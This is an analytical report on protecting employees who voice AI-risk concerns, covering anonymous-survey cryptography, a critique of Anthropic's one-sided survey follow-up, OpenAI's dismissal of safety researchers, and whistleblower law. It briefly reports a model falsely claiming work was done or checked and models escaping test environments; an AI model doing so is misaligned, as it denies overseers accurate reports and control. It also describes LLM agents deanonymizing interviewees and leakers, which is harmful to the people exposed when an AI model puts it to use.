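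P(result if she said "yes") ≤ e^ε × P(result if she said "no")

The same limit applies with "yes" and "no" swapped. The organiser chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. With ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so a manager who initially thought "yes" and "no" equally likely could become at most 62% sure of the new employee's answer. The published count would typically be off by two or three people, which hardly matters for a company-wide total of 42 but makes a result for a team of six useless. Repeated publication weakens the guarantee. After ten weekly updates, each with fresh noise, the factor could reach e^5, or about 148.

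*Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) describes a version in which the respondent's software adds the noise before the answer leaves her device. The software also sends a mathematical proof that it followed the procedure and that she holds a valid credential from some institution, which could be her employer. This would stop people from ignoring the procedure, as some did with the coin toss in Mississippi. Like other randomised methods, it needs a large sample.

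### Comments, writing style and work laptops

AI models have made it cheap to identify people from what they write. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. Using AI models with web search, Li traced 6 of 24 interviews to specific published works. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the works were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee.

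Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the interviewees in 33 interviews from the same set. Their AI agent named 11 people, and 9 of the names appeared correct when the researchers checked by hand. They also tested the agent on the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing names and other direct identifiers. It correctly identified 67% of the users and wrongly identified another 7%, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

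An employer trying to identify who wrote a comment would have an easier task than these researchers did. It would need to search only its own staff, and Lermen and colleagues note that matching gets easier as the pool of candidates shrinks. Their system extracted writing style among other clues, and an employer has years of staff emails and chat messages to compare with a comment.

An organiser can reduce the risk by using tick-boxes where possible and publishing summaries instead of quotations. Rewording the comments with a language model would disguise the writing style but not the details. Redaction has similar limits. When Li reported the problem to Anthropic, the company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

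None of these precautions help someone who writes her answers on a company laptop, because monitoring software may record the pages she visits and the keys she presses. Signing in can also expose her. *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*, an ASML project at Harvard, points out that ordinary sign-in through Facebook, or an email from a Gmail account, reveals personal information to the provider or the recipient.

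### Tokens and blind signatures

One-time codes let an organiser check employment and catch duplicate responses without asking for names. The organiser sends each employee a random code, and the survey accepts each code once. However, whoever sends out the codes can secretly record who got which. Employees could instead draw sealed codes from a box, which works well in one office but badly for a company spread over several countries.

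A blind signature solves this with mathematics. The organiser signs a token without seeing it, so there is no link to record. *TrustRate* (2024), a design for anonymous polls and reviews, uses a version built on the RSA encryption system. The organiser publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by N. Applied to a staff survey, it would work like this:

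1. The employee picks a random token m and a random mask r, and sends the organiser m × r^e.
2. The organiser confirms that she is on the staff list, ticks off her name, raises the number to the power d and returns the result. The three numbers fit together in such a way that this equals m^d × r.
3. She divides by r, which leaves m^d. This is the organiser's signature on her token.
4. Later, without giving her name, she submits the token and the signature with her answers. The organiser raises the signature to the power e. If this gives back m, the signature is genuine, and the organiser only has to check that nobody has already used m.

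For example, let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and let her token be 5 and her mask 2. She calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The organiser raises 7 to the power 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 28. She divides 28 by her mask to get 14. She then submits 5 and 14 with her answers, and they match because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. While her name was visible, the organiser saw only 7 and 28, which could have come from almost any other token with a different mask. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

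This catches the duplicates that "We Will Not Be Divided" could not, because the organiser can keep the list of used tokens indefinitely without learning whose they are. But the organiser must also keep a list of who has received a token. That list is harmless in a company survey if every employee gets a token, but for a letter criticising an employer, it would identify people who probably signed.

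Some systems avoid creating such a list. ANONIZE, as described in *PrePaMS* (2024), lets an organiser accept answers only from people they invited, without learning which of them took part. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) shows how to limit each person to one valid answer in a system where people sign as members of a group. The survey has to close before the group's key changes, or someone could answer once under each key.

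People outside the company can't issue tokens from its staff list, so they need another proof of employment. ASML built several for Psst, an organisation that works with whistleblowers. In one, the employee uses her work account to email a unique code disguised as a grocery list. Her company's mail system automatically adds a digital signature, which shows that the message came from there. An administrator who opens the email sees only a grocery list. But the email includes the employee's address, so she has to trust the people who check it to discard that address. A separate browser plugin confirms that her LinkedIn profile lists a verified work email, without collecting her name.

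StealthNote takes a similar approach for organisations that use Google's workplace accounts. An employee proves that she has such an account and can then post as an anonymous member of the organisation. But the company that hosts the site can still censor posts, as *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* notes.

*SeCritMass* (2024) describes another option, a petition whose signatures stay encrypted until enough people have signed, for example 100. The system then publishes all the names together, on the reasoning that a chief executive can't dismiss everybody. This protects signers if the petition falls short of that number, but they have to accept being named if it reaches it.

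Tokens also leave some simpler problems unsolved. If an employee collects her token at 2:02 and a response arrives at 2:03, the timing links her to the response, so the organiser should issue all the tokens before the survey opens. She could also give her token to someone else. A dishonest organiser could sign extra tokens and use them to submit fake responses, although publishing the number of responses would expose this if the total exceeded the number of staff.

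## Following up answers when the employer knows who gave them

A survey organiser can go back to someone whose answer looks like a mistake only if they know who gave it. Anthropic was able to do this in the survey supporting its February 2026 finding that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 staff surveyed first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted all five, and then reported that nobody in the survey believed the model met the threshold for automating that work.

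### Sixteen answers

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests. Its policy at the time set a threshold at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. If a model passed that threshold, the company would have to explain in writing the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Automated tests had once been enough to show that a model fell short, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. The finding that it fell short therefore rested primarily on the staff survey, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

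Anthropic asked respondents whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, which it grades "L4", within three months. It told them to assume better tools and scaffolding, the software that runs a model through a long task. Two said the model could already replace an L4, three said it was likely to within three months, and eleven said it was unlikely to.

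Several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or saying that it sped up their own work very little. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

That explanation is believable. The threshold was so high that a model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not have met it. Some respondents had seen Opus 4.6 finish a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some "handholding", and someone with that experience could easily have answered a less demanding question than the one on the form.

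However, one of the five never gave a new answer, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, learned this from correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic counted the person's only answer on record as a "no" even though it implied more risk.

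| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After the follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in the summary of its original review. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording in its Risk Report, a separate document that used the same survey.

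Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the first answers, but they appear about 170 pages after the system card's opening chapter, which gives only the final figure of none out of 16.

### An error check that runs one way

When an organiser rechecks only the answers that imply more risk, the count of those answers can fall but not rise. Here it could have fallen as low as zero, but it could not have risen above five, because Anthropic did not ask the eleven who said "unlikely" whether they had misread the question. One of them might have been judging the model as it was that day, without three months of new tools, or picturing a more senior researcher.

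Suppose each first answer has a one in five chance of being the opposite of what the person would say after a careful conversation. One of the five would then change to "unlikely", and about two of the eleven would change the other way. Rechecking everybody would move the count from five to about six, while rechecking only the five would move it to four. Each correction would be genuine, but the total would be further from the truth than if Anthropic had rechecked nobody.

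Most of the mistakes in this survey may have been wrong "likely" answers, since people who imagine an easier threshold will make that mistake more often than the opposite one. A lower count would then be right, but Anthropic could only have established that by also talking to some of the eleven.

If Anthropic contacted respondents because their answers were contradictory, it should have checked everyone's answers for contradictions. It found them in the answers of several of the five, yet it contacted all five. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Someone who reports working eight times as fast, but thinks the model is unlikely to replace a junior colleague, may also have misread a question. Anthropic doesn't say how the respondent who estimated 700% answered the replacement question.

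Selective follow-up could also affect the next survey. If staff hear from colleagues that only the more alarming answers lead to a direct message, some will probably choose a less alarming one to avoid the conversation.

### How much pressure there was

METR thought that staff might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. This fits the evidence that people admit more when they feel less exposed. But METR rated this pressure a minor issue and had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone. It had seen only summaries of them, so its assurance is weaker than if it had read the messages or spoken to the five.

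Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review under the terms of the pilot. METR wants to end that arrangement in future. METR published some severe criticism and reported no redactions, so the veto probably did not soften this review much.

Anthropic also had less reason to push for a "no" than it might seem, because it had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks whatever the staff answered. It made that promise when it released its previous model, and the promise covered every more capable model, to the standard that the threshold required. The aim was to keep compliance from depending on subjective judgements like this survey. Anthropic also described its case as more tenuous than for any earlier model.

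### Weaknesses that better follow-up would not fix

METR considered some other problems more serious than the follow-up. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported zero out of 16, although a 40% chance of crossing the threshold would be alarming. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

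METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially doubtful about predictions of what a model could do with better tools when they came from people who had not used the model for long. If people are sincerely mistaken, neither anonymity nor a careful interviewer will correct their answers.

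The wording may also have steered people. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", naming the safety level that a "yes" would have pointed to. The form opened with an explanation that the survey was a main input to ruling that level in or out. METR did not think it inappropriate to state the purpose. The label on the table containing the key question is harder to defend, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents learned what the company expected before they answered. METR rated both the title and the label as minor issues.

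The small sample was another minor issue. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. So even if the count of zero were undisputed, a sizeable minority of the staff could hold that view. Anthropic also had not drawn this sample at random.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also used the survey to support a much broader claim, that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development in key domains was "very low". This assumes that a model that can't replace a junior AI researcher also can't dangerously speed up AI research, or automate research in another field such as weapons. METR disputed the first assumption, arguing that progress could still become much faster if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. It thought the second was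 probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

### What an employer gains from knowing the names

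If the survey had been anonymous, the five people who misread the threshold would have stayed in the results as a 31% "yes", and nobody could have discovered the mistake. This is the best argument for letting a survey's organiser know who answered, and it is strongest for technical questions like this one, which honest respondents can misunderstand.

Names also help an analyst judge how much each person knows. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on power users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, it therefore included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. But Anthropic acknowledges that people can't form a good opinion of a model they have barely used. An analyst who knows who answered can check how much they have used the model and for what kind of task.

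An organiser can get some of these benefits without names. The form can include a question about how many hours the respondent has spent with the model, and descriptions of one imaginary model that just misses the threshold and another that just meets it. It can also flag contradictions before the respondent submits her answers, using rules that treat a surprising "unlikely" the same way as a surprising "likely". But these measures only catch misunderstandings that the organiser foresaw, and a conversation can uncover others.

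Giving more weight to experts carries the same danger as selective follow-up if the analyst does it after reading the answers. The analyst can easily find a reason why the person who gave an unwelcome answer doesn't really know the model. The organiser should decide in advance what counts as enough experience and apply that rule to everyone.

### Fairer ways to follow up

METR's recommendations covered the wording, the answer options and the sample, but not how to conduct the follow-up. The simplest way to fix the follow-up is to recheck a random sample of all the answers. This catches errors in both directions, and respondents can no longer infer from a message from the organiser that their answer was unwelcome.

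In a survey of 16 people, the organiser may as well recheck everyone's answers. If two of the eleven "unlikely" answers were mistakes, rechecking three of the eleven at random would miss both about half the time.

Sampling makes more sense in a larger survey. Suppose 160 people answer, 50 saying "likely" and 110 "unlikely", and an interviewer rechecks 20 from each group:

1. Of the 20 who said "likely", 8 change their answer. That is 40%, so about 30 of the 50 "likely" answers would survive a full recheck.
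2. Of the 20 who said "unlikely", 2 change their answer. That is 10%, so about 11 of the 110 would switch to "likely".
3. The corrected total is 30 + 11 = 41.

Rechecking only the first group would have given a figure of 30. The figure of 11 is rough, because with only 20 people rechecked, the true number could be from about 1 to 35. The organiser should recheck more of the larger group if there is time.

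Random selection doesn't remove the pressure of talking to one's employer. If everyone feels that pressure, a full recheck could lower the count as misleadingly as a selective one. An outside interviewer would help, especially one who asks everyone the same questions without having seen their first answers and gives the company only the totals. But an outsider knows less about what an entry-level researcher at the company does, and so may miss a misunderstanding that a colleague would spot.

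Outsiders can get this kind of access. According to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR interviewed a member of the company's AI R&D Intel team about the model's abilities. The interview did not check anyone's survey answers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. An organisation with access to all four could ask staff at each the same questions and compare the answers.

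The easiest remedy is to publish the first and final answers side by side wherever the result appears, with the number of people who gave each reason for changing. Anthropic reported that respondents had either been thinking of a different threshold or reconsidered, but it did not report how many gave each reason. The numbers matter because someone who misread the question was correcting an error, while someone who reconsidered after a message from her employer may have given in to pressure.

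### Whether a majority should decide

Before Anthropic followed up, 11 of the 16 answers were "unlikely", already a clear majority. Anthropic had used a majority rule for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model counted as below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this rule was far too lenient. He argued that if even a quarter of staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. He still thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but mostly because of other evidence.

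Anthropic set no cut-off in advance for Opus 4.6, saying only that it would expect a model past the threshold to get many "yes" answers from most or all parts of the company. Five of 16 is more than Greenblatt's standard of a quarter but less than a majority, so whether the follow-up was sound matters much more under his standard than under a majority rule.

Greenblatt has the better argument. A majority vote is a reasonable way to find out what staff want, but Anthropic was trying to establish a fact, and the people best placed to know it may be a minority. Anthropic asked respondents about their own domain, so if the model could replace junior staff only in infrastructure, the two or three infrastructure engineers in the sample would say "yes", the others would say "no", and all of them would be right. Publishing the answers by domain would show this, but in a group of 16 it would also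 nearly identify the people who said "yes".

### The surveys for later models

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar survey of 18 staff on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic did not follow up with anyone to clarify their answers, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6.

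This improves the published figures because readers can see what people first said. But Anthropic based its suspicion on a follow-up that could only have lowered the count, so it is weak evidence of what an even-handed follow-up would have found.

Anthropic described the results as consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. The blogger Zvi objected in *claude mythos the system card* that they were just as consistent with the model being one (a reader corrected a stray "not" in his wording). Up to five of the 18 people leaned that way, so he is right that the survey alone could not settle the matter.

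Neither survey appears to have been anonymous. Anthropic knew whom to contact after the first, so that survey was confidential at best. Anthropic doesn't describe the second survey's privacy terms, but it says it chose not to hold a clarifying dialogue, which suggests that it knew who had answered.

By then the survey carried less weight. Anthropic had changed its threshold, which a model would now meet if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short, mainly because of its own daily use of the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, based that judgement partly on dealings with employees. Staff views still informed the decision, but through conversations with a senior official who knew who was speaking,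 and outsiders had no answers to count. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for the judgement was hard to make clear to others.

Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported no survey on whether the model could replace a researcher. It relied on daily use, internal measures of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and examples of the model's mistakes from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of those uses the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it was not. Such records don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. But Anthropic was searching them for shortcomings, so this check was also one-sided. The card partly made up for this by describing four sessions meant to be typical, most of which Anthropic judged largely successful.

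The Mythos 5.1 card, from later in the year, has no such survey either. Anthropic quotes METR's suspicion there that staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity. Their average estimate was about fourfold. If METR is right, staff can overstate how much a model helps them as well as understate it, and Anthropic may have been correct to expect the Mythos Preview numbers to fall.

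## Retaliation and legal protection for named and unnamed speakers

An employee who gives an unwelcome answer in a company survey risks an awkward conversation, while people who criticise AI developers publicly under their own names have sometimes risked their savings or jobs. Nobody knows how often speaking out leads to punishment, because few cases are public and the two sides usually disagree about what happened.

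### Kokotajlo's equity

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, even though doing so meant he could lose his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned. AIWI puts that equity at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law would have given him little protection.

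AIWI also cites a claim in a forum post that such agreements had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees, and that only five of them had publicly confirmed their release. The post is weak evidence for either number, and OpenAI may have released people who never said so publicly.

An agreement that restricts what a person says applies whether or not she speaks under her name. Anonymity only makes a breach harder to detect. A former employee who has signed such an agreement and then talks to a reporter therefore has more to lose from being identified than one who hasn't signed.

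After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter. He also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside the company on people trying to publish research about the risks of AI with human-level abilities.

### Speaking after leaving

Many named critics speak only after leaving. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, wrote as he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web). Two resignations in September 2026 followed the same pattern.

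Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. Huamani (2026) writes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that David Robinson left OpenAI later that month and explained why in The Atlantic. In passages Zvi quotes, Robinson says he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and, as far as he knew, had never met a colleague there with experience keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

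Robinson's statement is easier to check than Coxon's because OpenAI could refute it by naming one such colleague. Instead, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, under his own name, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Coxon's charge that two companies are irresponsible is a judgement, but current colleagues supported parts of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes two of them, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead research teams at Anthropic. Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

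Some current staff criticise their employers by name. But people who lead teams are probably harder to replace than a new hire and would find another job more easily, so their willingness to speak is weak evidence of how safe a junior colleague would be.

Employees who resign can no longer be fired, but they may still fear losing equity or being blacklisted. Those who leave in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, so their statements overstate the average concern among staff, while statements by current staff probably understate it.

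### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had spoken out under their own names. As Zvi recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang had publicised her signature on "Pacing the Frontier", and Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

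The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*:

1. Over the summer Balesni argued inside OpenAI that developers should agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. He says that he sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.
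2. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the messaging app Signal.
3. On 1 September the news site The Information published details of how OpenAI's Astra model worked. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation.
4. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear.
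5. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

OpenAI has said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

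The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak said in a post that he was given the reason for his firing only verbally (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
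| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He leaked nothing and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI told the Journal that the use of Signal was unapproved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem, so it is unclear what was. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

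*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Several facts fit that view. The three were among the company's most vocal safety staff, lost their jobs on the same day, and received no written reasons. Other facts fit OpenAI's account. Somebody had leaked the design of a model, the three had been in contact with the man OpenAI suspected, and at least two of them had used self-deleting messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Because those messages are gone, they can't be used to establish whether the researchers did anything wrong.

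The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The best test would be to compare the three with other staff. Retaliation would look much more likely if some of the other people OpenAI's investigators questioned had also used disappearing messages with outsiders, but had never criticised the company and kept their jobs. It would look less likely if OpenAI had dismissed uncritical employees for the same conduct.

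OpenAI's silence is also weak evidence of whether its reasons were good, since a company could decide it is safer to say little in either case. Zvi mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee dismissed earlier, who says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for. Zvi thinks this made the company look worse.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections.

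The October case also shows how an unnamed disclosure can endanger people who speak by name. If the three are telling the truth, somebody else leaked the design, and OpenAI's search for that person led to colleagues whose views and outside contacts were already known. An employee who leaks to a reporter should consider who else her employer might suspect.

Korbak says that former colleagues now tell him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because staff can't tell which rule the three researchers broke. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

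They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with such organisations, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four of them, including METR. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. An employee who confides in Apollo Research, another of the four, can't count on her concern reaching the public, because Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

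### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* draws on 30 selected cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, in which insiders spoke without being named publicly. It classifies 16 of them as AI safety cases and publishes those alongside six cases of named whistleblowers. AIWI concludes that unnamed disclosures in one year outnumbered the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

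The collection gives examples of what can happen. In one, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. In another, eight people said OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. After a Meta employee disclosed an internal policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it.

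The consequences for the six named speakers varied. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Three of the six have founded organisations, and one still works at the company he or she criticised.

The collection can't show that speaking unnamed has become more common than speaking by name. AIWI chose 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, so the totals partly reflect its choices. The six named cases include Frances Haugen of Facebook and two former Google employees. Kokotajlo and the other public signers of "Right to Warn" count as one case, and Leike is not included. A list of everyone who has criticised an AI developer by name would be much longer.

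The category of unnamed insiders is also loose. The main source on xAI's Pentagon contract was a former Pentagon official. In a case about the use of xAI's chatbot to monitor US government workers, the insiders were people who knew about the monitoring, including federal employees. The case on OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics lists Achiam, who spoke by name. Several cases, such as the one on OpenAI's slow progress in building data centres, are more about money or management than safety. Most of these sources were probably confidential rather than anonymous.

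A smaller problem is that AIWI's summary attributes six of the sixteen cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its own list has seven OpenAI cases and six xAI cases. Another is that AIWI didn't contact the companies for their side.

Above all, the collection can't show how risky it is to speak, or how much anonymity reduces that risk. Suppose 40 people speak by name and 10 of them lose their jobs, while 400 speak anonymously and 20 lose theirs. The risk is 25% for named speakers and 5% for anonymous ones. A collection that includes five dismissed people from each group would make the risks look equal. To estimate the actual risks, AIWI would also need to know about people who spoke and kept their jobs, and about those whose warnings nobody published.

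The same selection affects AIWI's finding that all six named cases led to some change at the company. Cases in which nothing changed are less likely to become well known, and so less likely to be in the collection.

### Proving that the employer knew

Anonymity lowers the chance of punishment, but it can make punishment harder to prove. US whistleblower laws generally require an employee to show that her employer knew about her report. The Labor Department's regulations for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report fraud, are a typical example. A complaint has to show four things:

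1. The employee made a report that the law protects.
2. The employer knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. The employer took action against her, such as dismissing her.
4. The circumstances suggest that the report contributed to that action, for instance because one soon followed the other.

If an employee proves her case, the employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

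The second step is usually easy for someone who reported by name, because she can produce the email she sent. Someone who reported anonymously first has to prove that she was the speaker, and then that her employer had worked this out, which the employer can simply deny. The words "or suspected" help her a good deal, since she doesn't have to show that the employer was certain.

Six Meta employees gave the US Senate information about child safety in 2025, and four of them stayed anonymous to the public. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Grassley's office, describes a letter alleging that Meta later dismissed two of the four for cooperating, despite exemplary performance reviews. The two, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, have since gone public. Under the usual test for retaliation, they would need evidence that Meta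 knew or suspected they had been among the Senate's sources. For their colleagues who testified publicly, the testimony itself would show that Meta knew.

An employer that searches for the source of a leak may create evidence of whom it suspected. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, then gave it news articles to identify who had had access to the leaked information. If an employee on the resulting list lost her job a week later, the list would be strong evidence that the company suspected her. She would probably see the list only if she sued or a regulator demanded it.

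An employer searching for the source of a leak finds people who could have leaked, most of whom did not. An employee it wrongly suspects may be in a worse legal position than the real source, because she made no report that the law could protect.

Speaking anonymously can be safer even if it means losing legal protection. Suppose that a named speaker has a 10% chance of being punished and a 60% chance of winning if she sues. Her chance of being punished without a remedy is 10% × 40%, or 4%. If an unnamed speaker has a 2% chance of being punished and a 10% chance of winning, her chance of being punished without a remedy is 2% × 90%, or 1.8%. With these invented numbers, anonymity is safer unless the unnamed speaker's chance of being punished rises above about 4.4%. It could easily be higher than that in a team of six, where a manager can often guess who spoke.

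An unnamed speaker can preserve part of her retaliation claim by giving a lawyer a dated copy of the report before she sends it. This would prove that she wrote the report, but not that her employer knew she had. If the report is confidential, the person who received it could also confirm who made it, whereas with a fully anonymous report she has to keep the proof herself.

### The law in December 2026

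No single US law protects all whistleblowers. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal law that covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger applies only to government employees. Private-sector staff are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only people who report a breach of the law. An OpenAI employee who had warned the government in June about models escaping their test environment might have had no protection, because it isn't clear that OpenAI was breaking any law.

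| Rule | Who it protects | Which concerns | Unnamed reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Large developers must have an internal channel that accepts them |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended by the AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Protected if the employer later identifies the person |
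| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers | The speaker would probably have to show that the employer knew or suspected |

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars developers of the largest models from punishing covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report internally and anonymously, and must send whoever reported monthly updates on the investigation.

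SB 53 significantly limits which employees and dangers it covers. A member of a team that tests containment would probably count as a covered employee, but an infrastructure engineer who noticed the same problem might not. A danger qualifies only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger is that serious, so she doesn't lose protection just because the disaster never happens. But many worrying incidents, including the theft of answers from Hugging Face, look far smaller than that when an employee first sees them.

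The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people but protects only those who report breaches of the law. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Safety concerns can qualify because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. For example, an employee who saw her company conceal such an incident could report that as a breach.

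The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a person shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had other grounds. An employer could still argue that it didn't know who had reported, but it has the burden of proof. Member states decide whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports.

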